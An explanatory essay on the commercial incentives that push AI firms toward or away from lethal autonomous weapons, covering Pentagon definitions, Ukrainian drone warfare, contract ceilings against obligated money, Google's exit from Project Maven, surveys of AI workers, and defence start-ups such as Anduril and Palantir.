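# Commercial incentives for lethal autonomous weapons and for AI safety work

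## Terms, firms and kinds of money

A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) can earn money from armed forces that want weapons able to pick and strike targets on their own. It can also put money and staff into making AI reliable and controllable, and turn down customers whose plans it considers dangerous. Commercial incentives are whatever makes one of these courses more profitable than the other, including government contracts, investors' money, civilian customers, employees who may walk out, and the courts. The two courses can overlap. An arms maker has its own reasons to test its weapons, since one that hits the wrong building is a poor product, and a company can sell to the military while refusing certain jobs.

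The most important buyer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. At least one large AI company has written the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into its contract, so the policy's exact wording has commercial consequences.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense has its own in Directive 3000.09, which sets out how officials review, test and approve weapons with autonomous functions. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking it. A lethal autonomous weapon is a system of this kind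 that uses lethal force. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11.

The test concerns only what the person does, however sophisticated the machine is, so the category is wider than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the category includes ordinary equipment that armies have had for decades.

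Several kinds of system resemble autonomous weapons but don't count as them. A remotely operated drone has a person elsewhere actively controlling it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may do nearly everything else itself, including tracking, timing the shot and steering onto the target. The operator may select a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but a weapon instructed to attack "any tank of this model" counts as autonomous because that selection is too general. Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons.

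A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous under the directive, even if a sailor watches with a hand near the off switch. The Pentagon nonetheless exempts such human-supervised systems from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack and fire only at objects, not people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses more familiar labels: human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for full autonomy. The labels are handy, but they make it easy to miss that the directive counts the last two groups as autonomous.

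Contrary to common belief, American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it does not require a human in the loop, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can all happen well before launch.

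### One strike, step by step

An attack is a chain of separate tasks, which soldiers call the kill chain. Engineers can automate these tasks one at a time, as the think tank CNAS (2021) describes. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes how this worked in a 2025 strike near Borysivka, a small occupied village on the Russian border.

A Ukrainian surveillance drone found signs that an enemy drone team was using some abandoned warehouses. Another pilot tried twice to hit the site with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jamming cut the radio link both times. A pilot called Lipa and a navigator called Bober made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, an AI-assisted drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Bober compared the drone's pictures with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa said "Locked in" and flipped a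 switch. The drone lost its signal as it dived, but it kept adjusting its own course and speed and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

| Step | At Borysivka | How the person can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A surveillance drone spots signs of activity | Software searches the video |
| Identify | Bober checks pictures against a map | Software flags likely targets |
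| Select | Lipa and Bober settle on one building | Software chooses from its own list |
| Guide and strike | The drone flies itself after the switch | The person has already dropped out |
| Call off | Nobody can, once the link fails | Jamming or distance cuts the link |

Under the directive this was a semi-autonomous weapon, because two people had selected the building. The classification depends on the third row. The Bumblebee can already do much of what the second row describes. Rozouvan's *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* cites a source close to the manufacturer, who says that the drone's AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from" and that the company deliberately stopped short of full autonomy. So the only difference between this drone and a lethal autonomous weapon may be a design decision about who picks from the list. The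 last row is also odd, because a supervised autonomous gun with a working off switch leaves a person more power over the final seconds than this "semi-autonomous" drone did.

Other makers divide the work between operator and drone differently. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian start-up, sells a module that lets a pilot mark a vehicle on screen and then release the controls. By the summer of 2025 it worked from 2,000 metres away, up from 400 in early versions. With the Bolt-M, a small attack drone from the American company Anduril, the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike, according to the company in TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective*. In December 2025 The New York Times knew of no drone in the war in Ukraine that automated every step. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, also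 finds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, though it loosely calls a Russian drone, the V2U, "fully autonomous".

All this makes a company's promise to stay out of autonomous weapons hard to interpret. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified military work in February 2026 and said its technology would not be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower. It bars the technology from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". That policy requires appropriate judgment, not manual control, so there may be few such cases.

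OpenAI answers that its models run only in data centres, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The company also runs its own monitoring software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from the AI policy publication Transformer, counters that drones in Ukraine often split the work, with a cheap on-board chip judging what the camera sees while other software runs elsewhere. In the Borysivka case, a model in a distant data centre could search the video, flag the warehouse and rank it above other targets. A tired soldier could approve the suggestion in two seconds, and the drone could do the rest. A person would still have selected the target, at least formally, and OpenAI could say that it had kept its promise. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could say the same, as it accepts partially autonomous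 weapons and for now excludes those that take people out entirely.

Some analysts want to change the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants it to cover any software that can select and engage targets, whether the software is inside a munition or commands one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers an update sufficient. The difference matters to companies because, under the CSIS definition, a supplier of targeting software could count as a seller of autonomous weapons.

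### Three things called safety

People in this debate use "safety" for three activities that have little to do with one another.

Safety researchers try to make general-purpose AI do what its makers and users intend, and to let people correct or stop it when it doesn't. Their work concerns the model itself, regardless of how it is later used.

Weapon testing checks whether a particular system works as its users expect. The Pentagon requires realistic trials against an enemy who jams, spoofs and hides, and more trials when the software changes. It wants to avoid an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, or more collateral damage than the law and their own orders allow. Under its directive, reducing failures does not mean never firing. A weapon that passes every reliability test can still be a terrible idea, and lawyers review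 its legality separately.

Use limits are a supplier's rules about what customers may do with its product. They can reduce sales and conflict with the buyer's demands. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

A firm can do well at product testing, AI safety research or usage policy and neglect the others. A drone maker might test its product thoroughly, do no research on general AI, and sell to any army its government permits. An AI company might publish excellent research on controlling models and never learn how its chatbot behaves when connected to a missile battery. Transformer compares this with Waymo's driverless cars, which needed years of driving data and supervised trials and still work only in places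 the company has carefully mapped. Nobody has put general-purpose models through anything similar for combat. A usage policy doesn't make a weapon more accurate. When a company claims to care about safety, it helps to ask which of the three it funds.

### Who sells, and who pays them

Three kinds of firm compete for this work. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose models and gets most of its money from civilian customers, or from a parent company that does. A defence start-up, such as Anduril, Shield AI or the German company Helsing, is a young firm founded to sell to armed forces. Investors usually fund its early years and recover their money only if its military sales eventually become large. A prime contractor, such as Lockheed Martin, is an established arms maker that holds the main contract for a weapon and earns most of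 its revenue from governments, through programmes that can last decades.

The boundary between start-ups and established contractors is shifting a little. CSIS calls Anduril a "neo-prime" because the Army has given it and Lockheed Martin parallel contracts to lead teams of companies on the same project. Fortune (2026) describes the Pentagon as moving a few start-ups from small pilot projects to the large fixed-price deals that established contractors have long had.

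The source of revenue matters because the same contract can be trivial for one firm and decisive for another. In June 2025, OpenAI won a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million. The maximum value equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue the company then claimed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). A start-up with a few tens of millions of dollars in sales would have planned its whole year around such an award.

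### Reading the money

Large numbers in this field often describe money that nobody has paid and perhaps nobody will.

A budget request is the money a government asks its legislature for, and an appropriation is the money the legislature grants. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. The request shows how much the Pentagon wants to spend, but companies don't receive the money until Congress appropriates it and officials sign contracts.

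Contracts have a similar gap between the ceiling, which is the most a contract could ever pay, and obligated money, which the government has legally committed. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the history of OpenAI's $200 million award. The Pentagon announced a value of $200,000,000 and obligated $1,999,998 on signing, about one percent of that. At the time, Breaking Defense contrasted the deal with other big technology contracts, which spread their totals over many years and guarantee only a small part, because OpenAI's work had an estimated finish in July 2026. The deal has since come to look rather like those contracts. By 31 March 2026, more than nine months in, the total obligated was still about $2.0 million, the award's listed potential value had risen by one dollar, and the end date had slipped to June 2027.

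A much larger ceiling can commit just as little money. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril an agreement worth up to $20 billion over up to ten years, but the first order was for $87 million, less than half a percent of the total. "There's no money attached to it", the company's president, Matthew Steckman, told Breaking Defense (2026). He also called it "an ordering guide" (DefenseScoop 2026). The agreement folds in 120 to 130 existing orders, so part of the total isn't new business. The Army will commit funds only as it places each order, according to GovConWire. Such an agreement still has commercial value because it settles prices and terms in advance. The next sale needs far less paperwork, and a rival without an agreement is at a disadvantage.

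If investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a start-up, the company has raised $1 billion and has a valuation of $10 billion. It can spend the funds raised but not the valuation, which is the price of the whole company if every share were worth what the newest investors paid. A high valuation still puts pressure on managers, because those investors lose money unless the company becomes worth that much. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it makes a company look stronger after a good month.

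### The firm's sum

With these terms in hand, the choice in front of a firm comes down to simple arithmetic:

*gain from signing = expected contract profit + access and follow-on work − lost customers − lost staff − legal exposure − cost of safeguards*

The expected profit from a contract is usually much smaller than its headline value. For example, a contract might have a $200 million ceiling and $2 million obligated. If there were a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) that the government would spend the other $198 million, and the profit margin were 10 percent, expected revenue would be 2 + 0.2 × 198 = $41.6 million, and expected profit about $4.2 million. For a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue, losing one civilian customer in a thousand would cost $10 million in sales.

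Direct profit has little effect on a frontier lab's decision, which depends mostly on the other terms. Access seems to have mattered to OpenAI, which used its small award to launch a government programme and, in Breaking Defense's view, clearly expected more contracts. Safeguards also cost money, because OpenAI has to run monitoring software and provide security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. A defence start-up has few civilian customers to offend, and its employees knew they were joining a defence company, so contract profit and follow-on work make up nearly all of its incentive.

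Refusing business can also cost a firm money, which it has to weigh against the cost of accepting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is the company's own figure, and the policy may also have earned it goodwill in Washington. If a government can punish a supplier for refusing, the supplier may do better to sign even when the contract itself earns nothing.

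A manufacturer's accounts leave out harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as a family killed when a drone hits the wrong house, unless someone makes the company count it. Courts can do this by holding the company liable. Buyers can too, and the Pentagon does to some extent, since its senior reviewers must check before development starts that an autonomous weapon's design "accounts for risks to non-targets". Owners can also decline to build something that would sell, which is how the source close to Perennial Autonomy describes that company's position on fully autonomous targeting. The accounts leave out benefits to outsiders as well. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can hit military objectives with less risk to civilians. If that is right, a company whose weapon kills fewer civilians earns nothing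 extra for it unless the buyer is willing to pay more.

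## 2017 to 2021: Google leaves Project Maven and defence start-ups form

Google had to weigh these costs in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone video. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, started the programme in April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Work wanted software that would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst, first in the campaign against the Islamic State group. The team began with 38 classes of object, according to a Department of Defense article.

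Maven partly automated the finding and identifying steps of the kill chain. People still selected the targets and Google's software could not fire anything, so Maven was not a lethal autonomous weapon. Google employees objected because better video analysis could help the military aim drone strikes.

Special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme. After improvements, more than half of the detections were still wrong, although during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

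### The contract and the leaked emails

Google won its share of the Project Maven work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed, and the public learned of Google's role only in March 2018, from Gizmodo and The Intercept.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that in September 2017 Aileen Black, from Google's defence sales team, had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. As the programme grew, she wrote, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

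The Intercept read the $250 million as Google's expected revenue. Black may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme, and a later Department of Defense budget sheet makes that more likely. The Pentagon requested $221.2 million for Maven in fiscal year 2020 and planned about $45 million a year after that. Unless Maven also drew on other budgets, Google could not have earned $250 million a year from it, even as the only supplier.

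Black also cared about what Maven might lead to, and linked it to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. She probably meant JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up the security certification Google needed for such work, which she called "priceless".

Some people at Google worried about publicity over the Project Maven contract. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the story would be "red meat to the media" and could spoil the company's image as a maker of humane AI. Google's managers therefore knew about the reputational risk months before their employees found out about the contract.

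### The protest and the AI Principles

By April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times. The number later passed 4,000. The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They also made a commercial argument, warning of lasting damage to Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent", according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

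About a dozen employees resigned. One told Gizmodo, as Common Dreams (2018) reported, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, and that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

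Six days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose" is to injure people or "directly" help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

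This was much narrower than what the employees had asked for, and the Principles might not even have excluded Maven. Software that labels trucks in a video has labelling as its principal purpose, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how the labels are used, which the supplier may never learn. Google reserved the right to interpret the wording itself. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior executive, told staff that the internal ethics review had approved the new technology vendor for Maven, according to The Intercept (2019). That vendor was to run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

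A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* keeps the four exclusions but adds that the list "may evolve". Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

### Why refusing cost Google so little

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017. A total of $15 million over 18 months comes to $10 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of that revenue. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 percent.

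If Google had kept a tenth of the $15 million as profit, it would have made $1.5 million. If each of a dozen resignations cost the company $150,000 in recruiting and lost work, the total would have been $1.8 million, or $300,000 more than the profit. These figures are guesses, but the contract is tiny under any plausible ones.

The employees' threat to leave over Maven was credible because they could find similar work at Google's competitors. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* notes that large software firms earned most of their revenue outside defence and employed the biggest pools of AI talent. Google needed its engineers for the products that brought in nearly all its money, which gave them leverage. By the time Google staff protested against another Pentagon deal in 2026, layoffs and tighter control of internal communication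 had weakened this leverage, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

Google gave up more potential revenue in October 2018, when it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. JEDI was worth up to $10 billion in total and, at up to $1 billion a year, could have added nearly one percent to Alphabet's revenue. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its Principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. It might have lost the bid anyway. Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding, and Microsoft won in October 2019 despite protests from some of its own staff. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, so no company received the $10 billion.

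Military sales were also slow to arrive. Most defence purchases take years or decades to reach the battlefield, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which treated Maven's speed as a remarkable exception. The Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving. It let the contract run out, and Google remained free to bid for other work.

### What AI workers thought of military work

Alphabet had roughly 80,000 employees at the time, so the 4,000 who signed were about one in twenty. Surveys over the next three years covered people at other companies and universities, and their answers depended heavily on the kind of military work they were asked about.

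*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey went to 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of it. Of the respondents, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's exit from Maven, and 9 percent opposed it. Sixty-eight percent wanted the field to give AI safety research more priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey from 2016, though the two surveys defined AI safety differently.

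People in industry were more relaxed about the Pentagon in general. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses. Asked about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative. Respondents most often cited interesting problems as a benefit of such work and discomfort with how the Pentagon might use it as a drawback.

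The survey included a small experiment in which Aiken and colleagues gave each person one of five descriptions of an imaginary contract and asked whether they would work on it. Eighty-six percent (about 18 of 21 people) were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, compared with 42 percent (about 8 of 19) for giving US soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. With groups this small, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

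Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,178 software engineers who worked at defence contractors and Silicon Valley firms or had graduated from leading computer science universities. The Pentagon funded the study, according to its research plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. At three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision, according to a later report by CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind the 2020 survey.

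All these results warrant some caution. Only 4 percent of the people CSET emailed and about 1 percent of those RAND approached responded, and people with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply. Saying you would resign is also much easier than resigning. The dozen people who left over Maven were about one in 7,000 Google employees. But Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so it didn't really test whether the 31 percent who had threatened to resign would do so.

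The spread of opinion mattered more to employers than the average. A company with tens of thousands of engineers was bound to employ many who hated weapons work, while a new company needed only a few hundred people and could recruit them from the 38 percent who liked it.

### The gap between a prototype and a production contract

Small suppliers had a different problem, which was staying in business until the Pentagon bought their products in quantity. In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to bring in commercial technology. Offices like this could fund a prototype within months, but buying the finished product in quantity was a separate process. A military service had to want the product, include it in a budget request up to two years ahead, and wait for Congress to appropriate the money. Officials call a product with its own established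 place in the budget a programme of record. A successful prototype was not guaranteed to become one, and many start-ups ran out of money while they waited. People in the business call this gap between prototype and programme of record the "valley of death".

A hypothetical start-up spends $8 million a year and wins a $3 million prototype contract. It delivers the prototype after a year, the Army likes it, and the first production money arrives two years later. By then the company has spent $24 million and earned $3 million. Investors have to supply the other $21 million, knowing that the order may never come. A prime contractor can fund the same wait with income from its older programmes.

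Work had tried to avoid this problem with Maven by telling the team to build its software into existing programmes of record, in 90-day sprints. Elsewhere the complaints continued for years. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes a non-random survey of 111 commercial AI firms. Only nine had a negative opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, but the firms generally viewed its contract law and buying practices negatively.

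### Anduril

Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, founded Anduril in 2017 with Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. Stephens, Schimpf and Grimm had all worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers. Stephens was also a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, and Founders Fund backed Anduril from the start.

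Anduril responded to the prototype gap by developing products with investors' money and offering them to the government more or less finished. It took the risk that nobody would buy them, but it didn't have to wait for officials to fund each stage. Its first important product was a surveillance tower with cameras, radar and software that recognised people and vehicles. The early customer was the US border agency, which made the towers a programme of record in 2020 and planned to install 200. In June 2021 investors valued Anduril at $4.6 billion.

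Anduril's surveillance towers aren't weapons, but they recognise people and vehicles in video, which is close to what Google had agreed to do for Maven. Anduril also took on Maven work. Its founders talked openly about arming the United States and its allies, so the company had little reason to fear a staff revolt, and investors who objected could put their money elsewhere. Other founders also chose to work openly on defence, at Shield AI in 2015 and at Helsing in Munich in 2021.

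### Palantir and Maven after Google

The Pentagon had many other possible suppliers. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event for Maven, according to Air University, and Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. Google's algorithms also stayed in use after its contract ended in 2019. Another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the Maven work.

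Palantir gained the most. The company was founded in 2003, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund, was an early investor. In 2011 its software attracted 250 military users in Afghanistan within eight weeks, but selling to the Army itself was harder. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for failing to consider commercial products and won. From 2018 it worked with Maven's managers on a platform that put maps, video and the algorithms' detections in one place, which became the Maven Smart System. One person who worked on the programme told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". That may slightly overstate Maven's role, since in March 2018 the Army had also chosen Palantir and Raytheon to compete for a separate contract worth up to $876 million.

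In 2019 Palantir employees petitioned its chief executive, Alexander Karp, over the company's work for the US immigration enforcement agency, but he renewed the contract. Karp had long told employees and investors that Palantir existed partly to serve the military and intelligence agencies, so backing down would have harmed him far more than it harmed Pichai.

It is hard to say how much Google's exit delayed Maven. Kraus calls the exit a major setback, but the software reached more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. In 2021 a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for their deaths, arguing that better AI would have saved them. Maven played no part in that strike, and nobody can know whether a faster programme would have prevented it.

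Google's employees changed what their company did, at least for several years. They had no such influence over Palantir, and by 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was testing how the Maven Smart System could help it choose targets.

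## 2022 to 2024: War in Ukraine draws venture capital into weapons

Until 2022, start-ups that wanted to sell weapons mostly had to wait on customers who were in no hurry to buy. Russia's full-scale invasion that February made Ukraine a customer that needed weapons urgently. Ukraine had fewer soldiers than Russia and partly compensated with cheap drones, using as many as 10,000 a month according to an early estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

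Unlike a fighter jet, which an air force keeps for decades, a small attack drone is destroyed when it hits its target and has to be replaced. A supplier whose drones worked could therefore expect new orders for as long as the fighting lasted. But the revenue was modest for so many drones. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 each, 10,000 drones a month would bring in $120 million a year, split among many small makers.

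### Why jamming rewards autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary small drone needs to receive video and send commands. A jammer near the target blocks the commands with radio noise, and the video tends to break up as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. So the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, as it did twice at Borysivka before the Bumblebee got through.

Suppose an army sends ten drones at $1,000 each and only three get through jamming. The cost is $3,333 per arrival. If adding a $300 module that steers each drone autonomously through the last stretch allows six to arrive, the cost falls to $2,167 per arrival. The army pays 30 percent more per drone but about a third less per arrival, which creates a market for the module.

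This module only guides the drone to a target that a person has chosen, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. But if the link fails before the pilot has found a target, only a drone that can find and choose one itself is useful. As an alternative to autonomy, both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers can't affect. Progress on autonomy has been slower than sales claims suggest. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that drone autonomy still needs a lot of pilot involvement. Demand has still spread well beyond Ukraine. In September 2026 General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said American troops must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum", as Harper (2026) reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*.

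### Combat as sales evidence

Ukraine also gave companies a place to test their products. At the Brookings event *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), T.S. Allen, an Army officer who worked on Ukraine at the Pentagon, recalled that Ukrainian units pushed out software updates in days or weeks, while the Pentagon took months or years. Aditi Kumar, formerly of the Defense Innovation Unit, gave the example of the Switchblade, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. As she remembered it, the makers were still producing it in single digits when Ukraine was using it. The Pentagon then ordered far more and had the design changed as reports came back from the front.

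The performance of small drones in Ukraine helped American companies sell them to the US Army. The Washington Times (2024) reported that when the Army chose small drones from Anduril and Performance Drone Works in 2024, its chief of staff, General Randy George, pointed to what such drones had done in Ukraine.

Combat is better evidence of how well a drone works than a test-range demonstration, because the enemy is trying to stop the drone. The evidence is still incomplete, because a maker can choose which videos to show, and the buyer hears less about the drones that missed or hit something else.

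### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme that drew on Ukraine's experience to prepare for a possible war with China. The Pentagon wanted to field "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025. It called them "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks hoped to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, and to make an enemy spend more on shooting down a drone than the drone cost.

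The Department of Defense found about $500 million for the programme in fiscal year 2024 and asked for roughly the same again for 2025. Each sum is about 0.06 percent of a yearly defence budget of around $850 billion. Kumar said officials did not think they needed a bigger budget, so the first year's money came from existing programmes that were not going to spend all of theirs. This was quick, but less attractive to suppliers, because a one-off transfer doesn't turn a product into a programme of record.

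The systems the Pentagon named included the Switchblade 600 from AeroVironment, an older, publicly traded company, and Anduril's Altius-600, which can also attack by crashing into its target. Others, such as Anduril's Ghost-X, were for surveillance. Replicator's paperwork therefore used "autonomous" for more than lethal autonomous weapons, and buying the drones did not settle who or what would select their targets. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, thought the programme might speed up that decision.

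In December 2024 Kumar still expected thousands of systems on time and said "We're in good shape", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. By the deadline the programme had delivered hundreds, according to Allen, who had directed Replicator's first phase until a few months earlier, and other current and former officials. The Pentagon would not give DefenseScoop a number or a cost for *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Its inspector general examined whether the chosen systems met the needs of US forces in the Pacific, but the whole report is secret, according to the public notice for *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025).

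Allen called Replicator "mission accomplished" because thousands more drones were on contract and still coming off the production line when he left. He also thought ground forces probably needed about ten times what it had delivered. Other supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the real achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys. That claim has some support, since Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon later planned to buy about 60,000 small drones in a separate programme. But Replicator had missed its target, and people tend to defend such programmes in this way.

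Some of the problems were with the products. Responsible Statecraft, summarising an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, describes systems that were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and some that existed only as a concept when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones at once. Kumar's defence is that officials took some of these risks deliberately, to give new firms a chance to build up their factories. But a start-up that had promised its investors thousands of sales by 2025 would still have had to explain the shortfall to them.

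### What the $4.6 billion was

The growth of federal AI contracts from $355 million to $4.6 billion in about a year is often cited as proof that Washington was spending heavily on AI in this period. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) calculated the figures for the Brookings Institution in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*. They searched the descriptions of contracts from every federal agency for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and compared 489 new contracts from the year to August 2023 with 472 from the previous five years. This search would include a chatbot for a health agency but miss a self-guiding missile if its description used neither term.

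Both headline figures are potential values, or ceilings. Obligated money rose from $261 million to $675 million.

Most of the increase in contract ceilings came from 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. Together their ceilings totaled $4.14 billion, about nine-tenths of the $4.6 billion increase. The government had not obligated any money under these 251 contracts. Larson and colleagues suspected that officials had set the ceilings at the largest amount they were allowed to sign for, in case they wanted to place orders later.

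The figures also don't fully agree. If those contracts account for $4.14 billion, the others have a combined ceiling of about $420 million, which is less than the $675 million supposedly obligated. A government can't commit more than a contract's maximum, so some of the underlying records must be incomplete or wrong.

The obligated total did rise sharply, though. The earlier $261 million covered five years, or about $52 million a year, so $675 million in one year is about thirteen times the earlier rate. A follow-up, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives different dates for the same two batches of contracts, which make the increase about eightfold. The money was still small by military standards. The obligated total included $557 million from the Pentagon, according to Time, which is well under a thousandth of the Pentagon's budget.

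Writers who quote these figures usually drop the distinctions. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) reports the rise to $4.6 billion as a rise in the value of federal AI contracts, without qualification. A later article from Brookings itself describes the $355 million as money obligated and dates it to 2024. Potential value still far exceeded obligations by March 2026, when Denford and colleagues counted $91.8 billion in potential value and $7.2 billion obligated.

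### How a venture fund makes its money

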